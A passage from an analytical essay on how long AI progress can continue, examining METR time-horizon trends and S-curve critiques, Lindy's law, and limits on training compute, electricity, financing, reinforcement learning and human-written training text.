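This theorem is a precise version of the stack of S-curves described earlier. In it, growth slows at every inflection point, so a plot of the logarithm should bend downward long before the last curve flattens. METR's plot bent upward after 2024. The full two-part model can reproduce this, because the factor for reasoning stays at 1 until reasoning models appear and then rises quickly. But then the theorem doesn't describe the case it was meant to explain, and the two-part model fits because one can choose when the second curve rises and how fast.

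Ge and colleagues claimed less than their critics sometimes suggest. Their stated aim was to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They call continued exponential growth plausible. A version for a 2026 machine learning conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, has a much bolder title but states the same aim, and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. They were right that the data could not rule out a slowdown. But their inflection date depends on fitting the curve to minutes rather than to their logarithms, so it is hardly evidence that a slowdown had begun.

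### What later models showed

The simple S-curve, which earned Ge and colleagues first place in Alexander's "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall of Fame", could be tested within weeks. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection point, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. A logistic curve is above half of its ceiling after its inflection point, so a curve that passes close to GPT-5 must level off below about five hours. METR then estimated a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026. In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and, as The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports, put its horizon at 16 hours or more.

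The Opus 4.6 result alone was weaker evidence against the simple S-curve than it looked. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's 95% confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR had also changed its task set in January, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, and the same correction would lift the S-curve's ceiling to about seven hours. A true horizon of six or seven hours for Opus 4.6 would have been compatible with both the confidence interval and the corrected S-curve. The interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, lies entirely above the corrected ceiling, so it is better evidence that the simple S-curve was wrong.

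Since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was then using. There were about 230 tasks, and none took a person more than 30 hours. To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post with replies from METR staff, points out that Opus 4.6 succeeded in 98% of its attempts at the 82 shortest tasks, so those tasks provide almost no information about its upper limit. A METR researcher agreed that the model's true horizon was too long for METR to measure accurately.

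Near the edge of the task set, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, because removing the easy failures made the fitted curve steeper. The human times are also uncertain. METR probably overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times the most, and correcting for that might reduce the newest models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

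One of the main researchers behind the 2025 paper, writing for METR, considers the slope of the long-run trend more important than any one model's horizon. The tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings, so an error of a factor of two at one end of the record changes the long-run growth rate by only about 8%. This is less reassuring for judging whether growth is slowing now, because a recent shortfall of one doubling would be no larger than the measurement error. The choice of tasks alone can also change the recent trend noticeably. With the new task set of January 2026, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days with the old set.

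### Testing the two-part model

The results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview did not show whether METR's exponential or the two-part model was better, because the two curves nearly coincide until about 3 July 2026. Only results from models released after July could show which is better. Both curves were too low in the spring. Starting from GPT-5 and doubling every seven months gives a horizon of only about four hours for February.

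On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements from an enlarged task set with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon still doubles every 3.6 months.

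A work week is probably longer than the two-part model allows. Both of its components had passed half of their maximum by June 2026, so their product could at most quadruple after that. Extending the seven-month trend from GPT-5 to June gives about six hours, which puts the ceiling below about 25 hours, or below about 38 with the same 55% correction as before. The fitted model's true ceiling is probably well under these figures, because base capability had passed its inflection point 18 months before June and had little left to gain. This evidence is early and comes from a second-hand figure and a new set of tasks, but it goes against the dates Ge and colleagues fitted.

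Their general idea could still be right, because a product of S-curves would have kept rising if a third technique took over from reasoning during 2026. But the idea is testable only if its supporters say in advance what the next component is and how much it can contribute. Otherwise they can explain any continued growth by adding another S-curve. Ge and colleagues accept that this can't be determined from the data, and leave the question of whether there will be another breakthrough to people who know the field.

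Even if the trend on METR's tasks continues, it may also differ from the trend that a forecaster cares about. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the sceptic Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the measure covers only software development. METR replies that its horizons for 80% success are shorter but show a similar trend. It has also found exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. Horizons for visual computer use, for example, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, in the November update, METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful.

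OpenAI's internal data allow a rough comparison with real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate had more than doubled in seven months, unless the mix of tasks changed. But they still failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, at a time when METR's measure had reached about a week. Measurement noise can hardly explain so large a gap. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's data that the gap is widening, because the length of task that agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from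 June to October than an extension of METR's trend would suggest. Four months is a short period for such a claim, given how noisy these measurements are.

### When only the age of the trend is known

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For people who don't, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He gives the example of a geyser with a sign showing the time since its last eruption. If that was ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour is likely, but if it was 100,000 years ago, it would be an absurd coincidence for a visitor to arrive in the final hour before the next one.

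The rule follows from the assumption that we are looking at the trend at a random moment of its life. Suppose it has lasted a years and will last L in total. The fraction a/L is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least y more years if L is at least a + y, which means that a/L is at most a/(a + y). The chance of this is

P(at least y more years) = a/(a + y)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, as is common, which makes the trend seven years old in 2026. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is 2/9, or about 22%.

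The formula gives a seven-year-old trend an even chance of lasting at least seven more years, since 7/14 is one half, so the median is seven years. Alexander also calls this the average, but the mean is infinite. The mean equals the area under a/(a + y) for all future y, which grows without limit because the chance of a very long life shrinks so slowly. The same trend has a 10% chance of lasting at least another 63 years and a 1% chance of lasting at least another 693.

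For the mean to be seven more years, long lives must be rarer, for example by squaring the formula to get (a/(a + y))². The mean is then a, but the median falls to 2.9 years and the chance of an end within two years rises to 40%. The data on AI don't favour either version, and Alexander admits that he doesn't know what his choice of distribution would even mean for AI.

The choice of start date matters even more. The table uses the original formula.

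| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Median time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests | 14 years | 13% | 14 years |
| 2017, Alexander's earlier date for the start of dramatic progress | 9 years | 18% | 9 years |
| 2019, his usual date | 7 years | 22% | 7 years |
| 2024, when reasoning models appeared and the time horizon began to double faster | 2 years | 50% | 2 years |

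The last row may be the right one by Alexander's own wording, because he says that the median time until a trend changes shape should equal the time since its last change, and METR's trend changed shape in 2024. Extrapolating is much riskier with an even chance of a change within two years than with a 22% chance. But the next change could be another acceleration, so the chance of a slowdown is less than even. The METR author mentions an argument that the trend will eventually accelerate, because an AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon.

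The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people study trends that have become spectacular, and some become spectacular shortly before they end. The rule also ignores what continued growth would require. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would double 21 times in seven more years, growing by a factor of two million. Starting from 16 hours, it would reach about 17,000 years of full-time human work, and it is hard to say what a task of that length would be. Limits on the resources that must grow along with a trend can rule out such futures even when the curve alone cannot.

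Knowing even a little about those resources allows a sharper forecast. The essay *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models. Companies could increase their spending on it very quickly only while it was a small part of their computing budget, so the essay predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's data did not yet show this slowdown in November 2026, when the doubling time was 3.6 months. Unlike an inflection date fitted to 15 points, this forecast depends on a quantity that people can check separately: the share of computing power that companies already use for reinforcement learning.

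## Estimating how long AI computing power can keep growing

The computing power that companies can use for reinforcement learning, or any other method, depends on money, chips and electricity. Forecasters have tried to estimate how much the supply of each can grow.

Estimates of how long this growth can last usually start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Few technologies have grown so fast. At their peaks, mobile phone adoption doubled each year and human genome sequencing grew 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). At fivefold a year, training compute would reach even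 a limit a thousand times the present level in a little over four years.

### Three sources of growth

Training compute is roughly the product of three quantities:

training compute = spending on chips × price-performance × length of the training run

Price-performance is the computing power that one dollar buys. Because the three quantities multiply, their yearly growth factors do too.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers more than 500 computing clusters, which make up 10–20% of the world's capacity. The performance of the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year, while their cost grew 1.9-fold a year by Epoch AI's figures. Performance per dollar therefore grew about 1.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a similar figure for AI chips, about 30% more computing per dollar each year. Training runs have also become 1.4 times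 longer each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

Together the three factors give growth of 3.5-fold a year, somewhat less than the measured fivefold. An exact match would be surprising, because the estimates come from different samples of clusters and models, and companies have got more operations out of each chip by calculating with numbers that have fewer bits. The table shows what happens to each factor when it reaches its limit, if the economy grows by 3% a year.

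| Source of growth | Recent growth per year | Growth at its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 1.9-fold | 1.03-fold |
| Price-performance | 1.33-fold | 1.33-fold or less |
| Length of training runs | 1.4-fold | none |
| Training compute | 3.5-fold | 1.37-fold |

The length of training runs will probably reach its limit first. A company that trains one model for a year finishes with outdated chips and methods, and a competitor who started later with better ones can overtake it. Epoch AI therefore expects runs of more than about nine months to be a poor use of money. On the current trend, the leading models will reach that length in about 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). Companies could then make up for the lost factor of 1.4 by paying for more chips.

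Growth in training compute slows most when spending can grow only as fast as the economy. By the figures in the table, compute now doubles about every 6.6 months, and it would then double about every 26 months. Over five years, compute would grow about 550-fold at the current rate and about fivefold at the slower one.

Even a 1.37-fold annual improvement in price-performance may be optimistic. Bloom and colleagues found that chip designers have needed ever more research to keep improving chips at a steady rate. Sales of AI chips now pay for much of that research. If sales stop growing, research budgets probably will too, and price-performance would then improve more slowly.

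The slowdown would be gradual, because chips last for years and new ones add to the existing stock. Suppose the computing power added each year has long been 2.5 times the previous year's, and spending then stays flat while price-performance keeps improving by 30% a year. If no chips wear out, the total stock still grows by 78% in the first year, 57% in the second and 47% in the third, and its growth rate gradually approaches 30%. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect progress to stop abruptly.

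### How long spending can outgrow the economy

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a count that Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. If this kept growing by 77% a year, the time until it reached $30 trillion, roughly a year of US output, would be

T = ln(30/0.725)/ln(1.77)

or about 6.5 years. The result hardly depends on the exact size of the economy. Epoch AI equates $1 trillion with 3% of US output, which implies a total of $33 trillion and adds two months. Allowing for growth in output of 5% a year in current dollars moves the date to 7.3 years. The whole world produces somewhat over $100 trillion a year, and spending would pass that in under nine years.

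No country can spend its whole output on data centres, so spending growth must slow well before reaching that point. If it kept growing at the same rate, spending by the four companies would pass a tenth of US output in about 2.7 years, before the end of 2029. Nobody knows what share an economy would put into computing if AI made it much more productive, but each doubling of that share would allow only about 15 more months of growth at this rate.

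Part of the spending is unrelated to AI, and part takes place outside the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US output in early 2026, double the earlier share. Starting from that lower figure adds a year or two to the estimates above.

### The 2024 study of growth to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would bring training runs to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The study estimated the largest training run that each of four possible limits would allow by 2030.

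| Limit | Assumed supply in 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | equivalent of 20–400 million Nvidia H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

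The H100 was Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, and tokens are the word fragments into which models divide text. Latency sets a limit because a training run consists of many steps that must happen in sequence, each taking some minimum time. A company can process more data per step, but beyond a certain amount this improves training efficiency little.

Power was the tightest limit. The Epoch AI researchers' central estimate was that 8 gigawatts would be available for a single training run in 2030. US data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts, which would grow to 90 by 2030 at 15% a year. Uses other than AI would need 60, leaving 30 for AI. The largest AI company might get a third of that and use 80% of its share for one training run. The estimate is sensitive to the growth rate because the power left for AI is the difference between two large numbers. If total capacity grew by 10%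 a year, only 11 gigawatts would remain for AI, whereas growth of 20% would leave 59.

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts of power. It would take 5,000 times as much computation as training Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 27 megawatts, but the researchers expected more efficient chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer runs to cut the power needed per operation by a factor of 24. They concluded that such runs would probably be feasible by 2030 if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

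The estimate for power across several sites is useful despite its hundredfold range, because at fourfold growth a year, a factor of 100 takes only 3.3 years. A trend that started with GPT-4 in 2023 reaches the bottom of the range in 2028 and the top in 2031.

The trend has held so far. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, almost exactly what fourfold yearly growth from GPT-4 would give. At the same pace, the largest run would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2029. At 2.5-fold a year, it would reach that size in early 2032.

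Power for AI has grown faster than the study assumed. On its central path, all AI data centres in North America would have had a little under 10 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Epoch AI reports third-party forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by that date, although some of that capacity may be outside North America. The researchers had deliberately based their limit on what utilities and analysts already expected, so it covered only known plans, much as Hubbert's estimate of American oil covered only known methods.

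CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier expected growth in computing power to slow and researchers to turn to more specialised methods. It was right that the growth could not last indefinitely, but it expected the end too soon. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* later again concluded that computing power, investment and electrical power could all keep growing exponentially until 2030. It listed the most likely causes of a departure from this trend as a change in investors' mood, strict regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research.

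### Longer waits for larger projects

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, is more pessimistic. It argues that growth will slow because larger projects take longer to get from planning to use. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre for them takes one to two years, and building a new factory for advanced chips takes four to five. Investors will not commit a trillion dollars before they have seen what the previous hundred billion earned, so they wait longer between investments as projects grow.

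The paper's best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing power adds a year to the wait. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. Simple extrapolation put a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, and accounting for the longer waits moved the date to about 2035.

A simple model shows where a delay of that size could come from. Suppose a company grows in steps of equal proportion and each step takes one lead time. At 2.2-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If the lead time is L years at the start and rises by one year per tenfold increase, then growing by n orders of magnitude takes

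2.9 × (n + n²/2L) years

The second term is the delay. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is an increase of 1.8 orders of magnitude, so the delay is almost five years if L is one year, but only about two and a half if L is two. Epoch AI's table gives two to three years for projects of $10 billion to $30 billion, which suggests that 2035 is too late. Its estimate of how quickly lead times rise is also rough, since the article gives a year in one place and eight months in another.

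Lead times can also shrink. xAI built the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 122 days rather than the usual one to two years, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money.

A year later there was little sign of the slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, both faster than the forecast's 2.2-fold. But some of this growth came from chips that already existed. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI, which gave it about 300,000 H100-equivalents without a long wait for construction. Once companies can no longer find existing chips to rent, they will have to wait for new buildings and factories, so the forecast has not yet been fully tested.

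### Electricity

The power needs of the leading clusters have roughly doubled every year. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* gives a doubling time of 13 months, with the record rising from 13 megawatts in 2019 to 280 in 2025. Those two records alone imply a doubling time of about 17 months, so the figure depends on which clusters one includes. Epoch AI also found that the record for a single site has grown faster since mid-2024, doubling every ten months.

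The largest site in September 2026 was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with about 946 megawatts by Epoch AI's ranking. American power stations generated 477 gigawatts on average in 2023. If the largest site doubled yearly, it would use that much after

T = ln(477/0.946)/ln(2)

or nine years, and after seven and a half if it kept doubling every ten months. Small errors in the inputs hardly matter here either. If US generation has risen by 10% since 2023, that adds less than two months. If the 946 megawatts leave out cooling and other overhead, which typically adds about 20%, the date comes three months sooner.

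A single site will run short of power much earlier than that. The largest American power station, the Grand Coulee Dam, has a capacity of 6.8 gigawatts, and a site whose power demand doubled every year would need all of it in under three years. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported that, if the trends found by Pilz and colleagues continue, the leading cluster in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. Companies would probably find the chips and the money, but they might not find enough power.

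Developers can get around the limit on a single site, though not the limit on total supply, by dividing a training run among several sites. The sites exchange results only after each batch of data. Even on an 11,000-kilometre fibre-optic loop around the United States, distance would add only about a tenth of a second to each exchange. Epoch AI calculated that this delay would still allow runs of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP in 300 days.

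Chips are becoming more energy-efficient, but too slowly to stop power consumption from rising. Operations per joule have risen 1.28-fold a year since 2010, doubling about every 2.8 years. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, power consumption must almost double each year (2.5/1.28), as Pilz and colleagues observed. Price-performance also improves faster than energy efficiency, so newer chips use more power per dollar of purchase price. Epoch AI expected the cost of power to rise from about 20% of the cost of the chips to about 40% by 2030.

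Chips are still far from the physical limit on energy efficiency, but the easiest recent improvement, using shorter numbers in calculations, is close to its limit. Halving the length of the numbers from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the operations per joule. From 8 bits, only three more halvings are possible, to 4, 2 and 1. Even if models could be trained with single bits, the gain would be about eightfold, equal to a year and a half of growth at fourfold a year. New number formats have taken three to four years to become widespread, according to Epoch AI.

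### Supply in late 2026

The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between two generations of Nvidia chips. Other chipmakers were expanding quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

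Demand has grown even faster. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages in the spring because the company had too few servers. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026, so companies that rented chips got less computing per dollar, even though newer chips were better. Renters therefore benefit from the 30% yearly improvement in price-performance only if supply keeps up with demand; otherwise, chip owners keep the gain.

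Memory could hold back chip production. AI chips need stacks of fast memory beside the processor, and in 2024 manufacturers had already sold nearly all they could make until 2026. They raised output mostly by converting production lines for ordinary memory, which can't go on for long. Forecasters at the time expected the supply of fast memory to grow 45–60% a year after that. Computing power can then grow 2.5-fold a year only if each unit of memory supports about 1.6 times as much computing as the year before, or if manufacturers convert more lines.

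Connecting a data center to the electricity grid often takes longer than building it. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that new American power plants waited about five years for a connection, transmission lines took about ten years and a transformer could take two. xAI ran Colossus partly on mobile generators because the local grid could not supply enough power. A site that already has a large connection is therefore worth much more than one without. Anthropic obtained 1.43 gigawatts by leasing from five projects.

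Financing seems to be less of an obstacle, at least for now. Capital spending at five large technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so they increasingly have to borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how Anthropic financed a $50 billion programme that it announced when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can claim the chips, and Broadcom covers most of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of this supported debt pays 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% for the $4.5 billion without support. Lenders provided another $15.2 billion for the data centres, with similar support from Google.

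Epoch AI concluded that money is unlikely to be what limits growth in computing power in the near term. That conclusion rests on one company whose revenue then grew more than fivefold in five months, which is little evidence of what lenders would do after a bad year. The guarantors, Broadcom and Google, also earn money from the AI boom, so a slump would weaken them and the borrower at the same time.

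The Information, by contrast, calls capital the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, which is close to the roughly $45 billion implied by Anthropic's two sets of loans. At the lower figure, the 156 gigawatts McKinsey projects by 2030 would cost about $7 trillion. The four companies in the earlier example could spend that much by 2030 if their spending grew by only a third each year. If it kept growing by 77% a year, they would spend more than $15 trillion over the same five years. Investors could therefore pay for everything McKinsey projects without sustaining the present trend.

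### Gains that can happen only once

Some of the recent growth came from taking a larger share of something that already existed. A share cannot exceed 100%, so the formula for a substitute taking over a market, T = ln(1/s)/(g − r), also gives the time this kind of growth can last at most.

The largest companies have been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of them at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated that if they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's stock triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, they can't grow faster than the world's stock. For them to keep quadrupling, the whole industry would have to raise spending about threefold a year (4 divided by 1.3, the yearly growth in computing power per dollar). At that rate, spending that starts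 at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 would equal the entire world's economic output four years later.

AI chips have also taken a growing share of chip factories' capacity. In 2024, the expected production of Nvidia's H100 chips needed only about 5% of the capacity of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. If AI's use of these lines doubles every year while their capacity grows by 12% a year, AI will need all of it by around 2029. TSMC would then have to build new factories as fast as demand for AI chips grows.

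OpenAI used ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning in training o3 as it had for o1, released four months earlier. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* pointed out in May 2025 that this pace could last only until reinforcement learning made up a large part of total training compute, perhaps within a year. If it started at 1% of the total and grew tenfold every four months, while the total grew fourfold a year, it would catch up with the total in ten months. The starting share was uncertain, however. Reinforcement learning took about 20% as much compute as the earlier training on text for DeepSeek's R1, a model comparable to o1, but less than 1% for one of Nvidia's models.

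Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, worked out what this does to costs. If reinforcement learning takes s times as much compute as the earlier training, then increasing it tenfold multiplies the cost of the whole training by

(1 + 10s)/(1 + s)

If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing power as the rest of training, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. If the two use equal amounts, the same increase raises the total 5.5-fold, and as reinforcement learning's share grows further, the factor approaches ten. Ord estimated that by November 2025 companies had increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their training costs. Another millionfold increase would cost nearly a million times as much. At fourfold growth a year, companies could afford that after ten years, but at 1.37-fold growth it would take 44.

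For a time, companies could improve their models without larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it had used for GPT-4.5 half a year earlier. OpenAI got more from adding reinforcement learning to a smaller model than from another very large run. A drop in training compute from one model to the next therefore doesn't show that a company has run out of computing power.

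How much of this gain remains is a matter of judgement. A chart from xAI suggested that in July 2025 Grok 4 had used as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for the earlier training. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, Ord thought companies could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before the two were equal. He expected another tenfold increase after that, because GPT-4.5 had shown that OpenAI could pay for much larger runs.

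### Whether revenue can pay for further growth

Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", mainly because these gains will run out. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he added that compute had grown quickly partly because companies spent more and redirected existing chip production to AI. Neither can continue indefinitely, and new factories take years to build. His forecast is about AI progress as a whole, which could slow even if the number of chips keeps growing at its present rate.

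A participant in the discussion thread answered him with OpenAI's view that "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". If better models earn more, the revenue from each generation can pay for a larger successor, and costs can keep rising exponentially as long as revenue rises equally fast. Figures from early 2026 supported this view, with Anthropic's annualised revenue rising from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. But the same participant noted that if a model that can complete tasks twice as long is worth only twice as much, its revenue will not cover a cost that more than doubles. He thought it too simple to assume that value rises in proportion to task length, but he knew of no good data on how value depends on capability.

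The size of the economy also limits AI companies' revenue, because their customers' money comes from it. Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenue of roughly $72 billion in the spring of 2026. If computing power is to quadruple each year while chips improve by 30% a year, that revenue would have to grow about threefold a year to pay for it. It would then reach a tenth of present US output in the autumn of 2029 and all of it two years later. AI might raise this limit by making the economy grow much faster, but a doubling of US output would allow only about seven more months of growth at this rate.

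The revenue argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that money will run out in 2027, but it gives little support to fourfold growth in the 2030s. Before then, OpenAI and Anthropic would also have to keep outbidding other buyers for chips, because their spending on compute grows three- to fourfold a year while the computing power of new chips grows only 2.5-fold.

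## Estimating how long training data can keep growing

Larger training runs also need more data, which so far has mostly been text written by people. The stock of human text limits this growth. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), the amount of text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power spent on training grows fourfold each year. Unlike coal, text is not used up, so each new model can learn from the same pages as the last. Once companies are training on all the available text, datasets stop growing but do not have to shrink.

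### Dating the exhaustion of human text

If the largest training dataset has size D and grows at the rate r, and the stock of usable text is S, the formula for the time to a ceiling gives

T = ln(S/D)/r

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the first systematic attempt to estimate these quantities. They estimated the total stock of text in five ways, one based on the number of internet users, and got a range of 69 trillion to 71 quadrillion words. Developers preferred text that had passed some test of quality, such as books, scientific papers and Wikipedia, so the researchers estimated the stock of high-quality text separately. They counted digitised books, papers and public code, assumed these would make up 30–50% of a good dataset, and arrived at about 9 trillion words. The largest datasets had 2 trillion words and were doubling about every 16 months.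 On these figures, high-quality text would run out around 2024, and almost certainly before 2027.

In the revised version of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. (A token is about 0.8 English words.) They gave an 80% chance that the largest training runs would use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

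The date moved by four years for two reasons. Other researchers had found that models can learn more from carefully filtered web pages than from books and papers, which raised the estimated stock of good text fivefold. They had also found that a model can be trained on the same text several times, which raised it another two- to fivefold. As with shale oil, the supply itself had hardly changed, but people had learned to use more of it.

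Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than the first paper's central estimate of all high-quality text. Training datasets therefore reached the limit on the schedule forecast in 2022, but this did not stop developers, because they had already switched to filtered web pages.

In the revised paper, the largest datasets grow 2.4-fold a year. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, they would reach the estimated stock of 300 trillion after ln(300/15)/ln(2.4), or about 3.4 years. If the true stock is 100 trillion tokens, they would reach it in 2.2 years, and if it is 1,000 trillion, in 4.8 years. A tenfold uncertainty about the stock therefore changes the date by only 2.6 years, and doubling the stock adds nine and a half months. Allowing for the stock's 3% annual growth adds about six weeks.

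Villalobos and colleagues also made a projection from computing power. Training a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations. A widely used rule, known as Chinchilla after the model that made it famous, says that a given amount of compute does most good with about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 gives

D = √(20C/6)

so data needs to grow only with the square root of compute, or twofold a year if compute grows fourfold. At 5 × 10^28 FLOP a model would need about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole stock.

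Many developers deliberately train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends, because smaller models cost less to run and companies run them for millions of users. Using five times as many tokens per parameter requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute, which brings the median date forward to 2027. Using a hundred times as many would have brought it forward to 2025.

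A company that has run out of text can do the opposite and keep enlarging the model. The Chinchilla formula for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E, A, B, α and β are constants. If D stays fixed and N grows, the second term vanishes but the third remains, so improvement levels off. By the estimate of Villalobos and colleagues, the gain before this plateau equals what a hundredfold increase in compute would bring if text were unlimited. At fourfold growth, that is a little over three years of progress.

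### The datasets that companies have disclosed

The table gives the sizes of some datasets used for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker* quotes the figures for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 from the developers' reports. The figures for DeepSeek's models come from Kili Technology, a data company, and from the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

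| Model | Developer | Year | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Meta | 2024 | 15 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 14.8 trillion |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion |

If datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3, they would have reached about 86 trillion tokens in 2026. The largest dataset in the table is less than half that size. DeepSeek roughly doubled its dataset in about a year and a half, and at that pace it would reach 300 trillion tokens around 2030.

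This is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it looks, because OpenAI and Google did not publish the dataset sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and the sizes of the largest datasets of 2026 may also be unpublished. On the other hand, token counts can include things other than human writing. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI made its next model by training Kimi K2 on another 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images.

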